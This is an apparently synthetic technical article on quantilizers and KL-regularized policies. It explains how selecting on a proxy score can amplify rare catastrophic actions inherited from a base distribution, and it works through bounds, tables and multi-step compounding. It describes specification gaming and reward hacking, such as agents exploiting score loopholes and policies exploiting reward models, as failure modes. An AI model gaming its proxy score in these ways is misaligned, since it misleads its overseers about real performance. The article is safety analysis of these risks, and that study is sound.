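# Rare Catastrophic Actions Inherited from the Base Distribution in Quantilizers and KL-Regularized Policies

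## Limited optimization from a trusted base distribution

A quantilizer is an AI agent that tries to do better than ordinary behaviour without searching for the best possible action. It starts from a probability distribution over actions that its designers have some reason to trust, ranks the actions by a score, and picks at random from the top fraction. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in 2015. Developers of chat assistants often use a related method in training, rewarding a language model for high scores and penalizing it for moving away from its starting behaviour. Both methods limit optimization, but if the starting distribution contains dangerous behaviour, even very rarely, selecting for high scores can make that behaviour more common.

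### Why maximizing a score goes wrong

Designers can seldom write down everything they want from a system, so they score each action a with a measurable proxy U(a) that only approximates what they care about. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, reprints her example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market. Its score counts only profit. If the most profitable strategy would crash the market, a maximizer chooses it, even if the runner-up would earn only a cent less. The harm that the score leaves out is the action's cost, c(a), which is never negative in Taylor's original guarantee.

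The omission can be mundane. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalize doing so. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, collects cases from real systems. An agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly to hit the same boost and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that researchers evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over, which briefly produced a high speed.

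Suppose the proxy score is off by one unit on average across ordinary behaviour. An action that occurs once in a million times could be off by up to a million units and still be consistent with that average. So the score's accuracy on ordinary actions is almost no evidence of its accuracy on very rare ones. A maximizer ignores how rare an action is, and greatly overrated actions tend to get the highest scores. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a later post that extends Taylor's proposal to decisions made in many steps, calls this *extremal Goodhart*. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

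### What it means to trust a distribution

Taylor's remedy begins with a base distribution γ, also called the base policy because a policy is a rule that gives each action a probability. For example, γ could weight each action open to a person by how likely a person is to take it. An agent that uses the score to select from this distribution falls somewhere between a human and a maximizer, seeking good results by familiar means. MIRI gives the example of a system with the goal of curing cancer, which could lower cancer rates by making people die of something else first. That plan might score highly, but people pursuing a cure almost never act on it, so γ gives it very little probability and the agent will seldom choose it.

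To trust γ, the designers only have to believe that the average harm from acting as γ does is tolerable. They don't have to believe that every action in γ is harmless, or know which ones are not. This makes the approach attractive for harms nobody has thought of, since the belief can rest on long experience with how people behave. It also means that the approach depends entirely on γ, as MIRI acknowledged in the announcement.

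Satisficing is an older, related idea in which an agent accepts any action whose expected value exceeds some threshold. The standard objection is that building a maximizer and handing the job over to it would exceed almost any threshold. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this as long as γ gives such a handover very little probability. Its protection against every other dangerous action considered here depends on the same condition.

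### The quantilizer, step by step

Choose a fraction q between 0 and 1. Rank all the actions by U, highest first. Go down the list adding up the base probabilities until the total reaches q, and discard everything below that point. Then draw one of the remaining actions at random, keeping their relative frequencies under γ. In practice this means dividing each surviving base probability by q, so that the new probabilities add up to one:

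π(a) = γ(a)/q for an action in the top fraction, and 0 for an action below it.

An action that straddles the cut-off keeps only the part of its base probability that falls within the top q fraction. q measures base probability, not the number of actions, so the top tenth might contain a single common action or ten thousand rare ones.

In an invented example, a trading agent has ten strategies, A to J. Strategy A earns the most but crashes the market, and the other nine are harmless.

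| Strategy | Proxy score U | Base probability γ | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | Quantilizer, q = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (crash) | 100 | 1% | 5% | 6.7% |
| B | 60 | 4% | 20% | 26.7% |
| C | 50 | 5% | 25% | 33.3% |
| D | 40 | 10% | 50% | 33.3% |
| E | 30 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| F | 25 | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| G | 20 | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| H | 10 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| I | 5 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| J | 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |

With q = 0.2, strategies A to D fill the quota exactly, and each becomes five times as likely as before. With q = 0.15, the cut-off falls in the middle of D, so the quantilizer keeps half of D's base probability. The average score rises from about 22 under γ to 49.5 under the 0.2-quantilizer, and the chance of a crash rises from 1% to 5%.

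Carey notes that at q = 1 the cut-off excludes no actions, so the agent imitates γ. As q approaches 0, the agent becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that γ might produce. In the table, it already acts as a maximizer at q = 0.01, where strategy A fills the whole quota and the agent crashes the market every time.

No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, so the expected cost is at most 1/q times that of γ, as Taylor proved. According to the list of posts in GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, she published a version of the argument online on 28 September 2015. The full paper appeared the following year in the AAAI workshop volume *AI, Ethics, and Society*. GreaterWrong's entry describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design that anyone could readily build, which seems fair. Its simplicity lets one calculate exactly how selection affects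 a rare action and compare the result with the messier methods that developers use.

### Penalties and budgets on KL divergence

The most common of those methods limits an average where the quantilizer limits every action separately. For any new policy π, the density ratio π(a)/γ(a) is how many times more likely the action a has become. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average logarithm of that ratio, with the average taken under the new policy:

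KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/γ(a)).

The divergence, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The 0.2-quantilizer in the table multiplies the probability of every action it keeps by five, so its KL divergence from γ is log 5, about 1.61 nats. As *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) points out, the divergence is finite only if the new policy never does anything to which the base gives zero probability. A finite limit on KL therefore rules out wholly new actions but can still allow rare ones.

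A designer can apply the limit in two ways. A KL penalty subtracts a charge from the score, so that training looks for the policy with the largest value of

E[U] − β · KL(π‖γ),

where E[U] is the average proxy score under π and β > 0 sets the price of each nat. A KL budget fixes a maximum of K nats and asks for the highest average score within it. For the ideal policy the difference is mostly one of bookkeeping. If the best policy at some price β ends up K nats from the base, no other policy within K nats can have a higher average score, or it would have won under the penalty as well. A policy trained under either limit is a KL-regularized policy.

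The penalized problem has an exact solution:

π*(a) = γ(a) · exp(U(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, take the base and multiply each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula with calculus, but a shorter route is available. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, starts from an identity that holds for any policy π for which the terms are finite:

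E[U] − β · KL(π‖γ) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second subtracts a quantity that is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* must be the best policy. The argument requires Z to be finite, which Dymetman notes is always true when there are finitely many actions or the score has an upper limit. Otherwise Z can be infinite, and some scores are prone to this. Physicists have long known the formula for π* as the Boltzmann distribution. According to Dymetman, control theorists arrived at it in the 2000s, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it later.

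A large β keeps the policy close to γ. As β falls toward zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring actions that γ can produce. The quantilizer has the same two extremes, but the methods differ in between. For the ten trading strategies with β = 20, the KL-regularized policy has an average score of 53, a little above the 0.2-quantilizer's. Its KL divergence is 0.93 nats, against the quantilizer's 1.61, so by that measure it stays closer to the base. Yet it crashes the market 27% of the time, compared with 5% for the quantilizer. The exponential factor favours strategy A, whose score is an outlier, far more than any other. Because KL divergence is an average, limiting it still permits a large ratio of policy to base probability for one action if the ratios for the others are modest.

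### The same idea in language models

For a language model, an action is usually a whole response to a prompt, and the proxy score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys this kind of training and explains the KL penalty much as Taylor explained γ. Without the penalty, the policy may drift from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The starting point is typically a model already trained to imitate written demonstrations of good answers. Many people use "base model" for the network before it is trained on demonstrations, but in what follows, the base policy of a language model is usually the model just before reward training. Because that model is a learned imitation of people, using it as the base policy brings further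 problems.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between a policy trained on an ideal reward and one trained on a proxy scales with the error in the proxy and with 1/β, where β is the KL penalty coefficient. In its experiments on a safety task and a summarization task, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of the reward that the exact formula gives as attainable at a given KL divergence. The formula therefore describes the target of such training, and should be used cautiously to predict how a trained model behaves. Some developers have dropped the KL penalty altogether, so no explicit term in the objective holds their models near the base. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models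 as recent examples.

Best-of-N requires no further training. It draws N samples from the base and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the base is at most log N − (N − 1)/N nats, a bound that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) takes from earlier work. N therefore controls the strength of selection, much as q and β do.

### Base rate and amplification factor

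Many small losses and one catastrophic loss can have the same average cost, so it helps to track catastrophes separately. Let the catastrophe set C be the set of all catastrophic actions, and let the base rate p be the total probability that the base distribution γ assigns to C. The amplification factor is the total probability that the selected policy assigns to C, divided by p.

For the trading agent, C contains only strategy A and p is 1%. The amplification factor is 5 for the 0.2-quantilizer, about 27 for the KL-regularized policy with β = 20, and 4.9 for best-of-5. If the harmful strategy were instead H, which scores 10, the quantilizer would never choose it, and the other two methods would choose it less often than the base does. Selection on a proxy score can therefore make catastrophic actions more or less likely, depending on where they rank, which by assumption the designers don't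 know.

All of these methods reweight what the base already contains, so if p were exactly zero, no setting of q, β or N could produce a catastrophe. But a distribution broad enough to be useful will rarely have a p of exactly zero, and showing that it does would be even harder. If p is one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer can raise the rate of catastrophe to at most one in ten thousand. For a KL-regularized policy, the rate depends on more than p. In principle, the policy could multiply p by anything from zero to a million, and at a million every action the system takes is a catastrophe.

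## What the 1/q guarantee says about a rare catastrophe

The quantilizer's guarantee follows from its cap on the density ratio. For every action a,

π(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Multiply both sides by the cost c(a) and add up over all actions:

Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of γ. In MIRI's examples, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of γ, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that of γ. The proof doesn't depend on the proxy score or on which actions are costly, so it covers harms that nobody has listed. It does require that costs are never negative, because multiplying by a negative cost would reverse the inequality for that action, and the bound would no longer follow from the sum.

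To get from costs to catastrophes, let the cost be 1 for every action in the catastrophe set C and 0 for every other action. The expected cost is then just the probability of a catastrophe. That probability is p under γ, so it is at most p/q under the quantilizer, or 1 if p/q is larger than that:

catastrophe rate ≤ min(1, p/q).

### Where the catastrophes rank

How close the rate comes to this ceiling depends on how the catastrophic actions score. Let t be the share of C's base probability that lands in the top q. The part of γ that the quantilizer keeps then contains p·t of catastrophe, and dividing by q gives the exact rate:

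catastrophe rate = p·t/q.

The amplification factor is therefore t/q. For p = one in a million and q = 0.01:

| Share of C in the top 1% (t) | Catastrophe rate | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selection leaves the rate of catastrophe unchanged when t = q. This would happen if the score were unrelated to catastrophe, because about 1% of C would then land in the top 1% by chance. Selection raises the rate only when catastrophic actions are over-represented among the high scorers.

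Lowering q can raise or lower the catastrophe rate, because t changes with q. Suppose all of C ranks below the top 1% but within the top 2%. A 0.02-quantilizer keeps every catastrophic action and makes each one 50 times as likely, while a 0.01-quantilizer discards them all. If C is at the very top of the ranking, lowering q from 0.02 to 0.01 doubles the rate. A designer who doesn't know where C ranks can predict how the worst case changes as q shrinks, but not how the actual rate changes.

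A quantilizer can increase expected harm even when the total rate of catastrophes stays the same. Suppose 99% of C's base probability consists of low-scoring blunders, such as a trader mistyping an enormous order, and the other 1% consists of schemes that earn a high score by doing damage the score leaves out. A 0.01-quantilizer could then discard every blunder and keep every scheme. With t = 0.01, the total rate stays at one in a million, but schemes now occur once in a million decisions instead of once in a hundred million. If a scheme does more harm than a blunder, the expected harm goes up.

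### What an average cost hides

Trust in γ rests on its average cost, which doesn't show how the cost is spread across actions. Compare a steady base, in which every action costs 1, with a disaster-prone base, in which one action in a million costs 1,000,000 and the rest cost nothing. Both have an average cost of 1, so the guarantee limits the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer to 100 in both cases. With the steady base, the expected cost is always 1, however the agent selects. With the disaster-prone base, it reaches exactly 100 if the one bad action scores well, because quantilizing then raises that action's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000.

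The table adds an intermediate case and a much smaller q.

| Base distribution (average cost 1) | Worst expected cost, q = 0.01 | Worst expected cost, q = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 1 every time | 1 | 1 |
| Costs 100 once in a hundred | 100 | 100 |
| Costs 1,000,000 once in a million | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Limit from the guarantee | 100 | 1,000,000 |

At q = 0.01, the two lower bases have the same worst-case expected loss, but with one the agent loses 100 every time, and with the other it almost always loses nothing and occasionally loses a million. An organization that could absorb any number of losses of 100 might not survive a loss of a million.

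These worst cases follow from a general formula. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) considers an adversary who can reweight outcomes but cannot multiply any probability by more than a factor η. The highest expected cost the adversary can cause equals the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 1/η, which is the average cost over the worst 1/η of cases. A quantilizer has η = 1/q, so its highest possible expected cost is the average cost of the most harmful fraction q of γ. It reaches this maximum when the proxy score happens to rank more harmful actions higher.

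The result of this calculation for a rare catastrophe can depend on which definition of CVaR is used. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives two. The first finds a threshold that losses exceed with probability at most q, then averages all losses at or above it. In the disaster-prone base with q = 0.01, that threshold is zero, so the average includes every action and equals 1. The second minimizes t' + E[max(L − t', 0)]/q over all thresholds t', where L is the loss. It remains valid when individual loss values have positive probability, and it gives the correct answer, 100.

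The designers can use γ's average cost to bound p if they also know the minimum cost of a catastrophe. If γ's average cost is at most k and every catastrophe has a cost of at least M, then p is at most k/M, because otherwise the catastrophes alone would push the average above k. The quantilizer's catastrophe rate is then at most k/(qM). With k = 1, M = 1,000,000 and q = 0.01, this bound is again one in 10,000.

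### Why the agent draws at random from the top

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal among policies with this kind of guarantee. If a policy's expected cost must be at most 1/q times that of γ for every possible cost function, it must obey the cap on density ratios, meaning it cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does. Otherwise, it would break the limit under a cost function that is positive for that action and zero for all others. The quantilizer gets the highest average score under this cap by giving the top-ranked action its maximum probability, γ(a)/q, then doing the same for each action down the ranking until the probabilities add up to one.

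Designers could also cut off the very top, where the strangest actions might be. An agent that drew from between the 90th and 99th percentiles, for example, would avoid any catastrophe in the top 1%. But it would draw from only 9% of γ, so each remaining action would be about 11 times as likely as under γ, compared with 10 times for an ordinary 0.1-quantilizer. A catastrophe ranked just below the top 1% would therefore become more common. Removing the top makes sense if designers have some reason to think the danger is there, but Taylor's theorem covers the case where they have no idea where it is.

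Dropping the randomness is worse, because an agent that always takes the action at exactly the 99th percentile makes that action a million times as likely if its base probability is one in a million. Carey applies this to a family of algorithms that maximize a weighted sum of the score and resemblance to human demonstrations. When actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, any single action has a base probability of zero, so an algorithm that settles on one has no limit on its possible loss, however much weight it gives to imitation.

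### When hidden effects can be good as well as bad

Carey drops the assumption made so far that everything the score leaves out is harmful. In what he calls a robust reward problem, true performance is the sum of the proxy score U(a) and an unknown implicit reward I(a), which can be positive or negative. The designers also have demonstrations of the task, and the distribution of demonstrated actions serves as γ. The demonstrations are *k-adequate* if the average implicit reward under γ is at least −k. The idea is that a good teacher who forgets to put something into the score will still show it by example.

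If implicit rewards are never positive, this is Taylor's setting with the sign reversed, and a quantilizer's expected true performance is at least

E[U] − k/q,

where E[U] is the quantilizer's average proxy score. Now let the hidden benefits go up to some ceiling B. The guarantee weakens to

E[U] − k/q − B·(1 − q)/q.

The extra term comes from measuring each action's implicit reward by its shortfall from the ceiling, B − I(a). This shortfall is never negative, so the original proof applies to it. Its average is at most k + B under γ, and therefore at most (k + B)/q under the quantilizer. Subtracting this last bound from B gives the formula.

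The extra term can be much larger than the original one. Suppose each ordinary action brings a hidden benefit of 999, and one action in a million causes a loss of about a billion. The gains and losses nearly cancel, so γ has an average implicit reward of −1 and looks about as harmless as the disaster-prone base above. If the bad action scores well, a 0.01-quantilizer has an average implicit reward of about −99,000. Without the hidden benefits, k = 1 would have limited the average loss to 100.

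If hidden benefits and hidden losses are both unbounded, the guarantee no longer holds. Carey proves that every strategy except pure imitation can then do arbitrarily badly, even with k-adequate demonstrations. Any other strategy must take some action more often than γ does and another less often. If the first action has a large enough hidden loss and the second a hidden benefit that offsets it under γ, the average under γ stays acceptable while the strategy's expected loss can be made as large as one likes. For example, if γ chooses equally often between two actions, one worth +1,000,000 and the other −1,000,000, the average is zero. A 0.5-quantilizer whose score slightly prefers the harmful action will take it every time, although it has only doubled that action's probability.

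This may well be the normal situation for an agent whose actions have long-run effects. Ordinary human decisions could have enormous consequences, some good and some bad, that roughly cancel out, and a capable agent might be able to predict which decisions would turn out well and which badly. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

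In the mixed case, where hidden losses are bounded but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either pure maximization or pure imitation, never from a quantilizer in between. The actions a quantilizer discards might have carried the benefits that made γ acceptable, and every action it keeps might carry the worst loss. A maximizer has the same worst possible loss but gets the highest score. When that loss is a catastrophe, imitation usually offers a better guarantee than maximization.

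The catastrophe rate is still at most p/q, because that limit depends only on the density ratio. But if benefits can offset catastrophes in the average, a long record of good average results is no longer evidence that catastrophes are rare (that p is small) or mild, so the designers need evidence about p itself.

### Choosing q

Even where Taylor's guarantee holds, a quantilizer can fail because q is too large or too small, or because no value of q would work. The trading agent from the first example shows the trade-off. Strategy A crashes the market, has a base probability of 1% and ranks first, so t = 1 for every q below. The last two columns subtract the expected damage from the average score, for a crash that does 100 units of damage and for one that does 1,000, in the same units as the score.

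| q | Average score | Chance of a crash | Net result, crash costs 100 | Net result, crash costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 1% | 21.2 | 12.2 |
| 0.6 | 32.8 | 1.7% | 31.1 | 16.1 |
| 0.2 | 49.5 | 5% | 44.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 59 | 10% | 49 | −41 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100% | 0 | −900 |

If a crash costs 100, the best q is 0.1, and a larger q lets in too many mediocre strategies. If it costs 1,000, the best q is 0.6, and the agent can do little more than avoid the worst of ordinary behaviour. The designers would need to know the cost of a crash to choose between these values, but they used a quantilizer because they didn't know it. Taking the worst case over all cost functions with a given average under γ leads to the same calculation. The designers pick the q that maximizes E[U] − k/q, or have the agent do nothing if that maximum is below what doing nothing would achieve.

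No setting helps if the only high-scoring outputs are very harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works out both situations exactly for a small set of outputs, using selection methods other than quantilization. The base has an average true reward of 0.31. With one proxy score, stronger optimization first raises the true reward to about 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40. A second proxy overrates a bad output. Reweighting the outputs and best-of-N selection both come to favour that output and push the true reward below the base's, so the practical response is to find a better proxy.

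One alternative design keeps every action whose score is within some margin of the highest, whatever its base probability. This avoids the mediocre strategies but gives up the cap on density ratios. With a margin of 10%, the trading agent would keep only strategy A and crash the market every time. A more promising idea is to change the task so that safe actions can reach the top of the ranking. A designer could ask for a single paperclip, give no credit for a second one, and make simple wire-bending machinery available. Many ordinary plans would then get full marks, and an extreme plan could not score higher. This lowers t in the formula without changing p or q.

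### Selection measured in bits

The strength of selection can also be measured in bits. The essay *Optimization* proposes measuring any process that steers towards preferred outcomes by the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one it reached. The process's power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. By this measure, a quantilizer exerts about log₂(1/q) bits of selection, which is one bit for q = 0.5 and about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. Twenty bits are enough to hit a target that random choice would hit about once in a million tries.

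Twenty bits of selection are enough to make a one-in-a-million catastrophe certain if it ranks first. Each bit doubles its probability, which is about 0.1% after 10 bits, 13% after 17, and 52% after 19, and reaches 100% just before the twentieth. A catastrophe with a base probability of one in a trillion needs about 40 bits to become certain, so 20 bits would leave it at roughly one in a million.

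Useful achievements also require selection. If people working on a problem would find a solution once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs about 20 bits of selection to find it reliably, and at that setting the guarantee allows a one-in-a-million catastrophe to happen every time. A quantilizer is much better suited to tasks that people already do fairly well. Suppose a person steering a robot by joystick makes coffee successfully in half of all attempts. Using two bits of selection, which keeps the best quarter of what the person might do, would bring success every time if the score recognizes success, and would make no action more than four times as likely.

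Some critics take the comparison further and argue that a quantilizer is only a maximizer with a very short output. Suppose γ picks strategies by generating computer programs at random, with short programs more likely. A maximizer that may output n bits can use them to specify which of about 2ⁿ random samples to carry out, so it can score about as well as a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ. The quantilizer can also score about as well as the maximizer, up to a fixed difference in the number of bits. Since many researchers doubt that restricting an AI's output would make it safe, these critics see no reason to trust quantilizers either.

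The equivalence only covers how high a score each agent can reach, though, and two agents with the same score can do different amounts of harm. The fixed number of extra bits also matters for rare events, because seven extra bits multiply the worst-case rate by 128. And the argument assumes a base made of random programs. When γ consists of human behaviour, a few bits can only pick out things that people might do, so safety depends on what those things are as well as on the number of bits.

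### Is a relative bound good enough?

The guarantee limits the quantilizer's risk relative to the base distribution γ, not in absolute terms. Supporters see this as a strength because society already accepts the small chance of disaster that comes with letting people act, and a quantilizer raises that chance by at most a factor of 1/q. A maximizer has no comparable bound. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the argument with a large heap of apples, only one of which is rotten. An apple chosen at random is very likely safe, even if the person choosing couldn't vouch for any particular one.

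A quantilizer can make a catastrophe up to 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If one apple in a heap of a million is rotten, picking at random from the shiniest 1% raises the chance of getting it from one in a million to one in 10,000, provided the rotten apple is among them. Accepting a risk does not mean accepting one a hundred times as large. A regulator who tolerates one fatal accident in a million flights would not tolerate one in 10,000. Whether the higher risk is acceptable depends on how much harm the catastrophe would do.

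Critics reply that nobody knows p and that the extra risk falls on the worst outcomes. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a sceptical post about building quantilizers from models trained to imitate people, says that γ should be a distribution one can sample from many times without ever getting a bad output. Nobody knows how to write down such a distribution. As q shrinks, the agent also draws on less likely behaviour, which might be that of an exceptionally able person with bad intentions, or of something unlike a person. The post concludes that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous to the extent that it becomes more powerful. It adds that the gain is small for the effort, since reaching log₂(1/q) bits of optimization by sampling takes about 1/q samples.

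That conclusion is right about the guarantee but too strong as a prediction. Selection changes the agent's power and danger according to where the useful and catastrophic actions rank. If most catastrophes are low-scoring blunders, moderate selection makes the agent both more capable and safer. The critics' better argument concerns schemes that score well because of the harm they do, since a proxy score is likely to rank these highly. People rarely carry out such schemes, so we may learn little about them from records of human accidents.

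The objection about p is harder to answer. To keep the catastrophe rate below a tolerable level r without knowing t, the designers need p to be at most q·r. With q = 0.01 and r = one in a million, p must be no more than one in a hundred million. A million samples from γ without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that p is below about three in a million, so the rate after selection could still be as high as three in ten thousand. Establishing the required bound by counting alone would take about 300 million samples without a catastrophe. The talk *Low probability estimation* points out that a developer who can run a billion samples may well see no example of a failure rarer than one in a billion.

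A commenter on the sceptical post argues that the statistical trade-off matters less than whether the base is safe, and the arithmetic supports this. If p is one in a trillion, a 0.01-quantilizer has at worst a one-in-ten-billion risk of catastrophe, and few people would object to the factor of 100. If p is one in a thousand, the worst case is one in ten, and no sensible choice of q makes the design safe. These figures are for a single decision, and an agent that makes many needs a smaller p.

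## How the risk grows over many decisions

The limit of p/q applies to a single decision, and two effects raise the risk when an agent makes many. *Exposure* means that small risks add up over repeated decisions. *Compounding* occurs when a catastrophe takes several steps and selection makes each step more likely, so the increases multiply.

### Exposure

If every decision carries the same independent chance r of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n decisions is

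1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With p = one in a million and q = 0.01, r can be as high as one in 10,000. At that rate, the quantilizer has a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe over 10,000 decisions, compared with 1% for the base distribution γ. People acting as γ would reach 63% only after a million decisions.

To keep the total risk near 1% over 10,000 decisions, the designers need p to be about one in a hundred million. For a million decisions, they need it to be about one in ten billion. Forecasts of rare failures across a language model's many user queries use the same arithmetic.

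Real decisions are rarely independent. Suppose one trading agent in a hundred works in a market so fragile that 1% of the agent's decisions cause a crash, and the other agents never cause one. The average rate is still one in 10,000, but after 10,000 decisions each, only about 1% of the agents have caused any crash, and each of those has caused about 100. Dependence can therefore make at least one catastrophe much less likely than the formula implies. The chance never exceeds n·r, so n·r is a safe upper limit even when nobody knows how the decisions are related.

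### Compounding

Suppose a trading agent crashes the market only if it borrows heavily, puts all the money into one thinly traded stock, and sells everything at once. Under γ, each step has a probability of one in a thousand given the steps before it, so the whole sequence has a probability of one in a billion. Suppose each step also ranks in the top 1% of the options available at the time. A quantilizer that chooses every step separately with q = 0.01 takes each one with a probability of one in ten, so it completes the sequence once in a thousand attempts, a million times as often as γ. If the agent instead ranks whole three-step plans and draws one from the top 1%, it completes the sequence at most once in ten million attempts.

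| Steps needed, each with base probability 10⁻³ | Base | Quantilizing each step, q = 0.01 | Quantilizing whole plans, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹³ |

Over 10,000 attempts at the three-step task, the stepwise agent will almost certainly crash the market at least once, while the whole-plan agent has at most a 0.1% chance of doing so.

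The general rule is that density ratios multiply. The probability of any course of events is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and of the environment's responses. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so its probabilities cancel when one policy is compared with another. What remains is the product of the density ratios at each step. If none of them exceeds 1/q, the product over n steps is at most

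(1/q)ⁿ = q⁻ⁿ.

To keep the limit for a whole sequence at 100, a stepwise quantilizer needs q = 0.22 for three steps and q = 0.955 for a hundred. At q = 0.955, it discards only the worst 4.5% of its options at each step. Limits on KL divergence involve the same choice between limiting each token and limiting the whole response.

How much selection amplifies the probability of a catastrophe, up to the limit of q⁻ⁿ, depends on where each step ranks. If the score is unrelated to one of the trader's three steps, selection leaves that step's probability unchanged, and the amplification factor drops from 1,000,000 to 10,000. If one step falls outside the top 1%, the stepwise agent never completes the sequence. A longer sequence therefore gives selection more chances to block the catastrophe as well as to amplify its probability. But an agent that scores actions by their eventual profit will rank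 heavy borrowing highly once it can foresee the payoff.

Over many decisions, records of γ's behaviour also become less useful for judging whether a stepwise quantilizer is safe. Almost every action the quantilizer takes is exactly 1/q times as likely as under γ, so almost every sequence of n actions it produces is q⁻ⁿ times as likely. After 100 decisions at q = 0.5, the agent has followed a course from a set that γ would enter about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so no record of ordinary behaviour contains an example. Such a course need not be dangerous, since a driver who makes the better choice at a hundred junctions in a row has also done something very rare. But because nobody has observed γ behaving that way, the case for the course's safety has to rest on an argument about how harm arises.

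### When earlier choices make the base more dangerous

So far, each step has had the same base probability, but the danger of ordinary behaviour often depends on the situation. Suppose a trader takes on extreme debt one morning in a thousand. Ordinary trading that afternoon then causes a crash one time in a hundred, compared with one time in ten million on other days. Under γ, the total risk is about one in 100,000 per day.

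| How the agent chooses | Chance of extreme debt | Chance of a crash that day |
|---|---|---|
| Follows γ all day | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Quantilizes the morning only, q = 0.01 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Quantilizes morning and afternoon, q = 0.01 | 10% | 10% |

The table assumes that extreme debt and the crash both rank at the top. In the middle row, the agent imitates a human all afternoon and still crashes the market a hundred times as often as a human would, because it has already taken on extreme debt, which people usually avoid. If the afternoon is quantilized too, the risk rises to one in ten. Designers who measured γ's afternoon risk only on ordinary days would find one in ten million and conclude that quantilizing could raise it to one in 100,000 at most. An estimate of p for a sequence of decisions has to cover the situations the agent will reach, including those γ seldom reaches.

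### Repeated games and costs that add up

According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. She illustrates this with an agent that plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score. Under the base distribution γ, all numbers are equally likely. If the agent quantilizes each game separately with q = 1/8, both numbers always fall between 0.875 and 1. If it quantilizes the pair with q = 1/8, it draws uniformly from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5.

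Now suppose all the harm comes from pairs in which both numbers exceed 0.875. γ picks such a pair once in 64 plays on average, and the separate quantilizer picks one every time. Its expected cost is therefore 64 times that of γ, compared with 8 times for the joint quantilizer. The separate quantilizer also has a higher average total score, 1.875 compared with 1.67, so part of the extra risk comes from its stronger selection. A joint quantilizer with q = 1/64 would have the same limit on its cost as the separate one and an average score of 1.88. Selecting over the whole problem gives the best score for a given limit, but here the gain over separate selection is tiny.

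The separate quantilizer is much safer if costs are *additive*, meaning that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each game. The original guarantee then applies to each game, and the total expected cost is at most 1/q times that of γ, however many games there are. With additive costs, the risk grows only through exposure, because compounding requires harm that depends on the combination of actions.

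Taylor also explains why assuming additive costs can be dangerous. She imagines an AI that buys or sells one share of Google every minute, with γ choosing each option half the time. Another computer records a 0 for every purchase and a 1 for every sale, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. The AI could trade in a pattern that spells out the code of a hostile AI. Each trade would be at most twice as likely as under γ, so under an additive cost the behaviour would look at most twice as bad as γ's. But γ would produce that exact pattern with probability one in 2^1,000,000.

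Taylor doesn't expect separate quantilization to produce the hidden hostile program, and suspects that it is usually safe. Her example shows that the assumption allows a policy that should clearly be rejected. She leaves open whether some intermediate condition could permit separate quantilization and still rule out the hostile program.

### What it costs to choose whole plans

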